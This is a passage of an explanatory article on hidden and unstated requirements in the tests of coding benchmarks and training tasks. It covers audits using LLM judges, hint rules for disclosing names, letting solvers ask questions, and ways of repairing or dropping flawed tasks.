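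The second task concerns a website monitor that reports a site as recovered after a set number of successful checks in a row and includes a count of those checks. If two successes are needed, the reported count could be 2, or 0 if the tool has already reset it. All seven solutions gave 2 and the reference solution gave 0. The prompt has one meaning here but never specifies when the reset happens, so the defect is a missing detail. Every model skipped the requirement in both tasks, so ρ was 1 and did not distinguish the ambiguity from the missing detail, and an auditor still has to read the sentence to know which repair it needs.

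### Language models as judges

Having five engineers review every task is expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu tested whether language models could do it from the statement and the tests alone. They prompt the model to imagine competent developers who know the repository and have read the statement, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The model then decides whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass the tests. Contrived fixes and fixes that ignore part of the statement don't count.

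The model then follows much the same steps as the auditor of the export task. It lists what the tests require and marks each requirement as settled by the statement, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, it describes a reasonable fix that would violate it or explains why there is none. Finally, it gives the task a score:

- 1: the tests check what the statement describes.
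- 2: the tests add only what a careful reader would infer.
- 3: the tests accept one of several valid results, such as an exact message or a particular order.
- 4: the tests check how the programmer wrote the fix, for example by requiring a new name that the statement never mentions.

One faulty task in SWE-bench Verified is to stop a date field in a web form from crashing when somebody submits an enormous year. The test requires the program to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which the task description doesn't mention. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

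Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored each task, and the researchers flagged it only if both gave it at least 3. To measure accuracy, they collected 344 tasks whose status was already known. For faulty tasks they used 112 that OpenAI had left out of Verified because all three of its annotators thought the tests might reject valid solutions, and 75 Pro tasks that another team had repaired. For sound tasks they used 157 from Verified that the annotators had cleared and that at least 90% of the top 30 public systems had solved, with code that differed between systems. They adjusted the prompt on 138 of these and then scored the other 206 once.

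The two judges together flagged 89% of the faulty tasks and 4% of the sound ones. Claude alone flagged the same percentages, so adding the second judge did not improve the results on this test. GPT alone flagged 94% of the faulty tasks, but also 18% of the sound ones. On the 138 development tasks, a short prompt that named the four scores without defining them found 72% of the faulty tasks, compared with 81% for the full prompt.

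These were fairly clear cases, as Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge. Agreement between the two judges (kappa) was 0.82 on the 206 tasks but only about 0.6 on all of Verified and Pro, where their scores differed by at least two points on roughly one task in ten. The judges missed 22% of the faulty tasks from Pro, compared with 3% of Verified's rejected tasks. There were no known sound tasks from Pro, so nobody knows how often the judges wrongly flag sound Pro tasks.

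The judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). Judging cost about 7 cents a task. The judges cannot see the repository, so they may flag a requirement that existing code would settle. OpenAI's agents could check the code, but they would need more computing and time, so a team might use the cheap judges first and check only the flagged tasks against the repository.

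### Checking the flags by running code

Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags on failed solutions. They collected 2,186 solutions that the top 30 public systems had produced for 108 flagged Verified tasks and that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the requirements that the task statements left open, and 61% of the solutions passed when the researchers ran them again.

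Loosening any test will let more programs through, so the researchers repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. When they forced the model to loosen something, 29% of the failed solutions passed. When they let it decline, it left all 79 tasks unchanged. The difference between flagged and unflagged tasks supports the flags, but the model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges, so it may have repeated its earlier judgment. It also declined to change 15 of the 108 flagged tasks because it judged that the tests matched the statement after all.

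A solution that passes the loosened tests isn't necessarily correct. One Pylint issue is a request to stop storing data in a certain folder and follow a standard that puts it in `~/.local/share`. The original test requires a cache folder instead, and none of the top 30 systems passed it. All 30 passed the loosened test, which accepts nearly any full path that contains "pylint", including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use. The fault in the original task is more than an omission, because the issue points to one location and the test requires another.

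### Majority choices and reasonable alternatives

The two automated methods differ on requirements that most solvers would guess. Aggarwal and Hu tell their judges to flag a task if a reasonable correct fix would fail, even if most developers would choose what the tests require. Yao and colleagues count a requirement as inferable if most models meet it without being told. If nine programmers in ten sort the export with the oldest record first, the first method reports a hidden requirement and the second does not.

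This explains some of the apparent false alarms. The judges flagged four sound tasks, whose tests required a fixed order, an exact error message, a particular array shape and a particular internal collection. Nearly all the top systems passed these tests, so the requirements were inferable by the majority rule. By the stricter rule, the tests reject some correct solutions, and most systems passed because they were lucky or shared the developers' habits.

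The stricter rule suits training better, because a solver whose habit happens to match the tests hasn't inferred the requirement. The tenth programmer's export is correct, but training would make exports like it less likely. The majority rule is useful for deciding which faults to repair first, because the tests will reject more correct solutions when most models miss a requirement than when few do.

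### Counting names that only the tests mention

Names are the easiest hidden requirements to find automatically. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) credits Ganhotra with identifying *hidden naming contracts*, in which the tests require a name from the reference solution that appears in neither the issue nor the original repository. A short program can collect the names that the tests import or call and search the issue and original repository for each one. A person then needs to check only the names it can't find. A solver may still be able to infer some of these. For example, if a project already has `export_orders` and `export_customers`, a solver could reasonably choose `export_returns`.

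None of the audits gives a separate total for names. OpenAI counts them together with other implementation details, for a total of 49 of the 138 Verified tasks (35.5%). The closest figure is the number of tasks that Aggarwal and Hu scored 4, which is 39 in Verified (8%) and 115 in Pro (16%). This is probably too high for names alone, since the score also covers special return values, internal data and private functions.

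The Pro figure is notable because that benchmark's statements list interfaces with their names and signatures, which should prevent this fault. The 115 tasks with a score of 4 are also spread unevenly across the eleven projects. Teleport and Flipt account for 50 of them but supply only 161 of the 731 tasks, while none of NodeBB's 44 tasks has a score of 4. A developer who builds a training set from a few projects should therefore check each project separately.

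### When every attempt makes the same choice

Another way to look for open questions is to generate many solutions to a task with a model and compare how they behave. Several research teams treat differences in behaviour as a sign that the statement is underspecified. This resembles Davis's proposal to compare ten readers' interpretations of a sentence. Sampling solutions this way assumes that they will differ when the statement allows more than one behaviour.

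Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B. One of their benchmarks was a set of short Python problems from MBPP that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs for each problem. For 50% to 73% of the rewritten problems, depending on the model and the type of defect, all ten programs gave the same outputs on the benchmark's test inputs, so the method would have missed the defect.

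In many cases the shared behaviour was also wrong. This *detrimental semantic collapse* affected between 23% and 55% of the rewritten problems and at least 10% of the original MBPP problems. One of the original problems is to find the maximum value in a list that contains whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number, but the tests require the largest whole number.

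Adding attempts rules out alternative behaviours slowly. If a model chooses a different behaviour with probability ε on each attempt, ten attempts all agree with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰. For ε = 0.26 this is about 5%, so ten matching programs rule out, with 95% confidence, only alternatives that the model would choose more than about a quarter of the time. Ruling out alternatives with a probability above 1% takes about 300 attempts per problem. The researchers estimate that this would cost over $391 for MBPP's 378 short problems with Claude, and a task in a large repository would cost far more per attempt.

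The experiment used small problems and deliberately damaged statements, so its percentages may not apply to real coding tasks. A model may also write identical wrong programs because the problem is too hard for it. On LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult competition problems, rewriting the statements hardly changed how often a model gave the same wrong answer every time.

An auditor can still use matching attempts, because she has the hidden tests and the reference solution. If all the attempts fail the same check in the same way, she should compare that check with the statement. This would have caught the four unstated strings in the SETA task, where five attempts by GPT-5.4 failed identically. It would not catch a hidden requirement that all the attempts happen to meet, which is one reason to list the tests' checks as well. Differences between attempts don't prove there is a fault. If the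 tests accept records in either order, for example, it doesn't matter that half the programs put the newest first.

### Removing a detail on purpose

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, start from sound tasks and damage them. A language model divides the statement into pieces of information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for how likely its removal is to make the task fail and one for how easily a solver could guess it. The pieces to remove first have the highest value of

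criticality × (1 − guessability)

In the export task, "from the last 30 days" might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, for a combined score of 1. A sentence about the date format would have a combined score of 0 if every other export in the repository used the same format.

The researchers then run AI agents on the shortened task several times and compare the results:

- If every attempt fails, the missing piece is *outcome-critical*.
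- If some attempts succeed and the results vary, the task is *divergent*.
- If every attempt succeeds, the removal is *benign*, because the agents could infer what was missing.
- If every attempt fails in the same way, the shortened text may be a complete request for something else. A language model judges whether it is, and the researchers discard the task in that case.

The last rule prevents a false alarm. Without "from the last 30 days", the instruction covers all the records, and an agent that exports them all has followed it. The judge has to distinguish this from collapse, where the agents agree on a reading that the remaining text doesn't settle. It can't do so from the agents' results alone, because they look the same in both cases.

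The researchers made 233 shortened versions of 13 office tasks in a simulated software company. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 had become different tasks. So agents could seldom work out the missing information, though the procedure favoured removing pieces that looked important and hard to guess. In another benchmark, of software tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task in at least one of three attempts. It solved 60.5% of the versions with one piece missing and 38.7% of those with two missing. Part of this drop arises because the researchers chose half of these versions from those the agents had always failed.

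The labels depend on the number of attempts. A solver that guesses evenly among the twelve programs for the export task will fail three times in a row 77% of the time, so three attempts would usually make a divergent task look outcome-critical. Wording also matters. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it, because agents confidently made wrong assumptions.

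These tasks are useful for an audit because somebody knows exactly what is missing from them. A team can mix some of them into its ordinary tasks and count how many of the gaps its reviewers or AI judges find. If the team doubts that a requirement marked "inferable" really is, it can delete a stated requirement of the same kind and check whether solvers still meet it. For tasks from public projects, it should run this test on recent code, because a model that remembers the original change will seem to have inferred the requirement.

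## Repairing an underspecified training task

An audit ends with a list of things that the grader checks and the statement leaves open. Whoever maintains the task set can repair each of them in one of four ways:

- Add the missing requirement to the statement. This fits when the check matters to the person who wants the software, or when the tests can't run without it.
- Change the grader so that it accepts every solution the statement allows. This fits when the check comes from an arbitrary choice in the reference solution.
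- Let the solver ask questions. This fits when somebody, or a model playing the user, can answer them.
- Drop the task. This fits when nobody can establish what its author wanted, or when a repair would cost more than a new task.

### Naming a reading or adding a rule

An ambiguous statement already contains the intended reading, so the repair only has to rule out the other one. In the CooperBench task that allowed "colon or hyphen" as separators, the grader required all the separators in a string to match. Adding "use the same separator throughout" makes that requirement explicit without changing the tests or the reference solution, or giving away how to write the code.

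The grader could accept both readings instead, but this usually weakens the test. In the export task, the grader would have to pass a file with either 52 or 352 records, so it would no longer check which returns belong in the file.

Clarifying the existing wording can't fix a hidden requirement, because the task statement never mentions it. Another CooperBench task asked for JSON and CSV support, but its grader also required YAML. Someone has to either add YAML to the statement or delete the YAML test, depending on what the task is for.

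The statement of the task with the output entry "csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv" doesn't cover file paths that contain a colon. Yao and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that tells the solver to split each entry at its first colon and treat everything after it as the destination. The official tests don't check this case, so the task needs the sentence only if somebody adds a test for it.

The Pylint task's tests import `get_annotation`, a function the task description never mentions. A looser grader could run pyreverse and look for the type in the finished diagram, so that any function name would pass. It should also accept several layouts, because the user asked only for "something like" `a : String`.

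### Which names to disclose

Adding too much to a statement can make the task overspecified, meaning that the statement fixes choices that should be the solver's or gives away part of the solution. In a benchmark, this makes a model look more capable than it is. In training, the model earns rewards for following somebody else's plan. If the task becomes so easy that every attempt passes, GRPO gives every attempt a score of 0, just as it does when they all fail, and the model learns nothing.

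*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* examines this problem for names, such as those of functions, classes and files. In several benchmarks, a person or program looks at the reference solution and the hidden tests, then writes hints that are added to the task. The paper separates the decision about which names a hint should disclose from the decision about how much to reveal about each.

Their rule for the first decision, DefUse, compares the code and tests before and after the original change. It discloses

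(D<sub>code</sub> ∩ U<sub>tests</sub>) ∪ (D<sub>tests</sub> ∩ U<sub>code</sub>)

where D stands for the new names that a set of changes defines, U for the new names that it uses, ∩ for "in both" and ∪ for "in either". In the export task, the code defines `export_open_items` and the tests call it, so the hint discloses that name. If the reference solution also has a helper function, `format_row`, that no test calls, the hint leaves it out. The second half of the rule covers names that the tests define. For example, a test might create a return with a field called `refunded_on`, which the reference solution reads. A solver whose code looks for `refund_date` would fail.

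The task statement has to include any name that the code and tests share. The original developer chose that name freely and the tests require an exact match, so a correct solution that uses a different name can fail. Names that the code and tests don't share can't affect any result, so disclosing them would only reveal how the developer organised the code.

The second step is sound for names but doesn't extend to other hidden requirements. A DefUse hint for the export task would give the function's name but not the sort direction or the column headings. The first step is slightly too strong, since a solver can work out some new names from the project's conventions.

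### How much to reveal about each name

For the second decision, the researchers recommend a format they call Declaration, which gives the name of a piece of code, its kind (such as function or class), its file, whether that file is new and, for a function, its arguments. For example, one SWE-bench Pro task adds a function to Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that picks a suitable language setting. The Declaration hint specifies `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)` in a new file called `locale.py`. A fuller hint for the same task also gives the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the exception to raise, but it is thirteen times as long and leaves the solver less to work out.

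The researchers compared their rule with the selection rules of three benchmarks. Doc2Feat discloses new names that appear in both the code and the tests, even if neither defines them. FEA-Bench discloses every new definition. SWE-bench Pro relies on human engineers, whose choices the researchers approximated with a program that selects many more names. The table gives the results for 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with all hints in the Declaration format.

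| Selection rule | Names per task | GPT 5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0 | 58.8% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| DefUse | 1.2 | 69.5% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Doc2Feat | 4.8 | 70.2% | 19.8% | 16.0% |
| FEA-Bench | 7.7 | 71.8% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 17.2 | 72.5% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

GPT 5.6 Luna solved 91 tasks with 1.2 names per task and 95 with 17.2, so the narrow rule seems to reduce its score very little. The reduction is larger for the two open models. DeepSeek solved 17 tasks with DefUse and 29 with the widest rule, and MiniMax solved 20 and 29.

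These figures come from one attempt per task, which is a serious limitation. A second comparison used hints that contained only names. The condition without hints should be the same in both comparisons, but GPT 5.6 Luna solved 77 tasks in one and 85 in the other. That difference is twice the gap between the narrowest and widest rules for this model. The gaps for the open models are more likely to be real because they are larger than the differences between each model's two runs without hints.

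Results on the other benchmarks are mixed, and the samples are smaller still. On 40 FEA-Bench tasks, DeepSeek solved 16 with DefUse and 13 or 14 with the wider rules. On 31 Doc2Feat tasks, GPT 5.6 Luna solved 17 with DefUse and 22 with the widest rule. On 40 Java tasks, DeepSeek solved 3 without hints, 13 with DefUse and between 12 and 15 with the others.

Even a real advantage for a wider rule would be hard to interpret, because the extra names could raise the solve rate by supplying details the solver could not have known or by revealing how the developer divided up the work.

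The researchers also varied what the hint reveals about each name, using the 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks in which DefUse finds something to disclose. The Declaration hint raised GPT 5.6 Luna's solve rate from 55.9% to 73.5%, DeepSeek's from 10.3% to 29.4% and MiniMax's from 2.9% to 14.7%. Names alone didn't help GPT 5.6 Luna, which solved 54.4%, probably because the tests also require the function to be in the right file and accept the right arguments.

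An ablation, which adds or removes parts of the hint to see what each contributes, gave these results for DeepSeek on the same tasks:

| What the hint reveals | Tasks solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 |
| Names | 15 |
| Names and kinds | 14 |
| Declaration | 20 |
| Names and descriptions of behaviour | 29 |
| Declaration and descriptions of behaviour | 49 |

The descriptions help most, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them from the reference solution. To find out how much of the solution they contain, the researchers had GPT 5.6 Luna rate each part of the hints from 0 to 3 on three scales. Necessity is how hard it would be to find the information without the reference solution, disclosure is how much of the solution it contains, and guidance is how far it directs the solver's actions. The summary score is

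necessity − the larger of disclosure and guidance

Function arguments scored 2.45 and names 1.76, while the short and long descriptions scored 0.03 and −0.13. The researchers take this as support for stopping at Declaration.

The long descriptions that Declaration leaves out scored 1.82 for necessity, almost the same as names at 1.88, so they often contain information a solver could not have found. Some of it may be behaviour that the tests require. Removing the descriptions avoids spoilers but can leave requirements hidden, so somebody still has to check the tests for them.

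The ratings are uncertain. Three ratings of the same item agreed 94% of the time for function arguments but only about 41% of the time for descriptions. The solve rates for descriptions are also unstable. In another experiment, DeepSeek solved only 19 of the 68 tasks, 30 fewer than in the table's last row, with hints that should have contained nearly the same information. The researchers laid out the text differently and warn against comparing the two figures directly, but the gap suggests that the layout of a hint may matter as much as its content.

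### Writing the statement from the tests

Hints repair existing tasks, while *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid underspecification when writing new ones. In its 186 tasks, a model must build a complete software project from a written specification, starting with an empty folder and no internet access. An engineer and a language model first write the hidden tests, using an existing project as the reference, and then write the specification to match the tests.

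The engineers require every behaviour the tests check to be in the specification or to follow from a standard convention of the field. They also require the tests to check every behaviour in the specification. They compare the tests with the specification one assertion (a single check in a test) at a time. When a test depends on a choice that the specification leaves open, they either state the choice in the specification or loosen the test to accept any reasonable one. The specification omits internal structure that the tests don't check, such as helper functions and the arrangement of files.

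The tests use only the software's public interfaces, so there are far fewer names to disclose. Similarly, the Interface Contract in *Zero2Repo* gives the package names, commands, arguments, return types and error types that the tests use to interact with the software.

Large tasks need careful checking for hidden requirements because one is enough to fail a solver that gets everything else right. Half of the tasks Ding and colleagues wrote have 38 or more tests. If each test had an independent 1% chance of enforcing something unstated, a task with 38 tests would have a 1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32% chance of containing at least one hidden requirement.

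Ding and colleagues check each task they write in several rounds. One AI reviewer compares the tests with the reference project without seeing the specification, looking for tests that are trivial or depend on one way of writing the code. Another compares the specification with the tests without seeing the reference project, so it can't use the original code to fill gaps in the specification. Models then attempt the task, and a reviewer decides whether each failure comes from the model's code or from the task. Another agent repairs the faults before the next round.

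They later applied the last kind of review to 744 attempts by four models. The judge, Claude Opus 5, attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 attempts (3.9%). Ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts (2.2%) into passes. This rate is low for such large tasks, but a similar review had already been used to clean them up, so this one may miss the same faults. The judge may also blame a task wrongly if it misses a requirement stated elsewhere in a long specification.

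A looser test also needs checking, because it may accept wrong programs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran its tests on three programs for every task. The reference solution and a different program with equivalent behaviour had to pass, and a program written to break one requirement had to fail. One alternative program per task is a modest check, but it can catch a test that accepts only the reference solution.

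### The export task after repair

Twelve programs fit the export task's statement, and the grader accepts only the one that includes open returns, puts the oldest record first and writes column headings for an empty period. Suppose the author says that closed returns don't belong in the file and that the order matters, because warehouse staff work down the list from the top. The statement becomes:

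> Export open orders and open returns from the last 30 days, sorted by creation date, oldest first.

The second "open" chooses a reading, and "oldest first" adds a missing detail. A solver that guesses evenly now has only the empty period to guess, so its chance of passing rises from 1 in 12 to

1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3

The chance that eight attempts all fail falls from about 50% to (2/3)⁸, or 4%.

The author has no preference about the empty period, so the grader should change. A new test runs the export on data in which the only order is 31 days old. It passes if the program finishes without an error and writes no file or a file without records. A message, an empty file and a file with only headings all pass, so a solver that gets the rest right now passes every time. Mentioning the headings in the statement would also have worked, but it would have pointed solvers to a case that a good programmer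 should notice without help. But if the accountant's bookkeeping program reads the file, the headings matter and belong in the statement.

### Letting the solver ask

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether questions can make up for missing information. They define underspecificity as missing information that would prevent an expert from solving the task, and reserve "ambiguity" for wording that is vague or has several interpretations. Their tasks therefore lack content. They had GPT-4o reduce the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to short summaries without the important details, and gave six models the tasks in three settings:

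- *Full*: the model receives the complete issue.
- *Hidden*: the model receives only the summary and can't ask anything.
- *Interaction*: the model receives the summary and has to question a simulated user, another copy of GPT-4o that has the complete issue. If the issue doesn't contain the answer, the user replies that it doesn't have the information.

All six models solved more issues when they could ask a simulated user questions, by up to 74%, but none did as well as with the complete issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its result with complete issues, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 54%. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, which a person reporting a bug often doesn't. Most models solved more issues when they obtained this information, but they asked for it in only 9% to 31% of issues, so it may account for a small part of the gain.

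The models were much worse at noticing that they needed to ask. In a second experiment, each received either a complete issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. Under the strongest encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 82% of the summaries and 3% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked at any level of encouragement. These models are old now. The summaries left out more than real users usually do, so the gaps should have been easy to notice.

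Li and colleagues tested newer models on tasks based on real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. Before coding, the model could ask any number of questions of a simulated client that knew all the requirements. The table shows the share of 100 tasks that each of two models completed.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
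| All requirements in the statement | 75% | 71% |

Letting the solver ask questions helps greatly, but putting the same content in the task statement helps more. Nine models stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the first request. A solver can't ask about a case it hasn't considered. In the export task, it might ask about returns and the sort direction but not about the empty period, which would leave it a 1 in 3 chance of passing.

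A tool for asking the user questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by 13 percentage points on tasks with one missing piece and by 42 on tasks with two. But Pu and colleagues note that questions also interrupt the person and delay the work, and that people lose trust in a system that asks too much. Some models ask too many questions and others too few. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted between 2.6 and 6.0 questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked the most, including about things it could have found in the code, while the Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code before asking.

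Giving a model more opportunities to ask questions doesn't always help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of Li and colleagues' tasks when it could ask questions only at the start, but 26% when it could ask them throughout its work. Li and colleagues suspect that it confused old assumptions with new answers. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), where models turn informal descriptions into formal specifications, a configuration with Claude Sonnet 5 passed fewer tasks on the first attempt when it could ask up to ten questions.

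Letting the solver ask questions saves less work than it seems to. The simulated user can answer only if someone has already written down the missing requirement, which could then go in the task statement instead. The user's answers also need checking. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a second model sent back 561 of 4,418 draft replies, and 46% of those changed from wrong to right. Without that check, about 6% of all replies would have misled the solver. A question phase is therefore worth building mainly when developers want to train the skill of asking. The reward should then include a penalty for each question, or the solver has no incentive to look for an answer in the code first.

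### Dropping the task

Some task statements don't give a repairer enough information to fix them. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team found instructions of only a few words with no context, and tests that checked something entirely different from the described task. Without the original developers, a repairer would have to invent the task.

Dropping flawed tasks works best for large training sets, where automated pipelines can supply replacements and some mistakes are tolerable. The Qwen Team compared its AI judge with human labels, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Given examples and the reference solution, the judge scored 91 out of 100 on whether an instruction was clear and 81 on whether the tests matched it. Wrongly dropping a sound task from a set of thousands does little harm. In a benchmark of a hundred handmade tasks, the same mistake removes 1% of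 the test, so adding a sentence to clarify the task may be better.

Dropping many tasks can also change what the set covers. Li and colleagues left out design work because it is hard to grade objectively. A model trained only on the tasks left after such exclusions will get little practice with the requests that people find hardest to put into words.

### Should the statement contain every graded detail?

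Under Ding and colleagues' rule, a solver is responsible only for requirements it can read or that the field takes for granted. The case for applying this rule to all training tasks is that a solver can't be at fault for missing a requirement it had no way to know, and that rewarding a lucky guess teaches the solver one developer's habits.

The Qwen Team objects that human intent is never fully stated. People often can't describe everything they expect until they see a result that gets something wrong, and nobody can list all such cases in advance. A model trained only on complete specifications might therefore do badly with ordinary requests. Some benchmarks omit many details for this reason. Requests in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) state an intention and a constraint. For one request about purchases that come too late to count, the solver has to work out from the project's code which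 file to change, what format the data is in and how to define the cutoff. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), half of the tickets have 148 words or fewer, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

The objection is right about intent, but a statement has to cover only what the grader checks, which is less than everything a person wants and may be short. The *ExpertCrowd-SWE* graders have a median of ten criteria, so a 148-word statement has about 15 words for each. The solver can choose how to write the rest of the 471 lines. A statement's length therefore doesn't show whether a task has hidden requirements.

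Developers can also train models to infer details that a task statement omits, without imposing hidden requirements, as long as the solver can find the evidence. The export task's statement can omit the date format because the shop's other exports show it. If the statement omitted "oldest first" and the code gave no clue, the solver could only guess the order. The *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* request about late purchases is fair if the project's code or documents establish the time limit, which an auditor can check.

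The hardest cases are preferences that a real user has but never wrote down. A sensible guess is useful there, and a model could learn which guesses most users like. A grader built from one past code change can't teach this, because it rewards whatever that developer chose. The training signal would have to come from many users, and the Qwen Team does use feedback from real users as a reward for some kinds of work. When a particular user's preference matters and no evidence settles it, the solver does better to ask.
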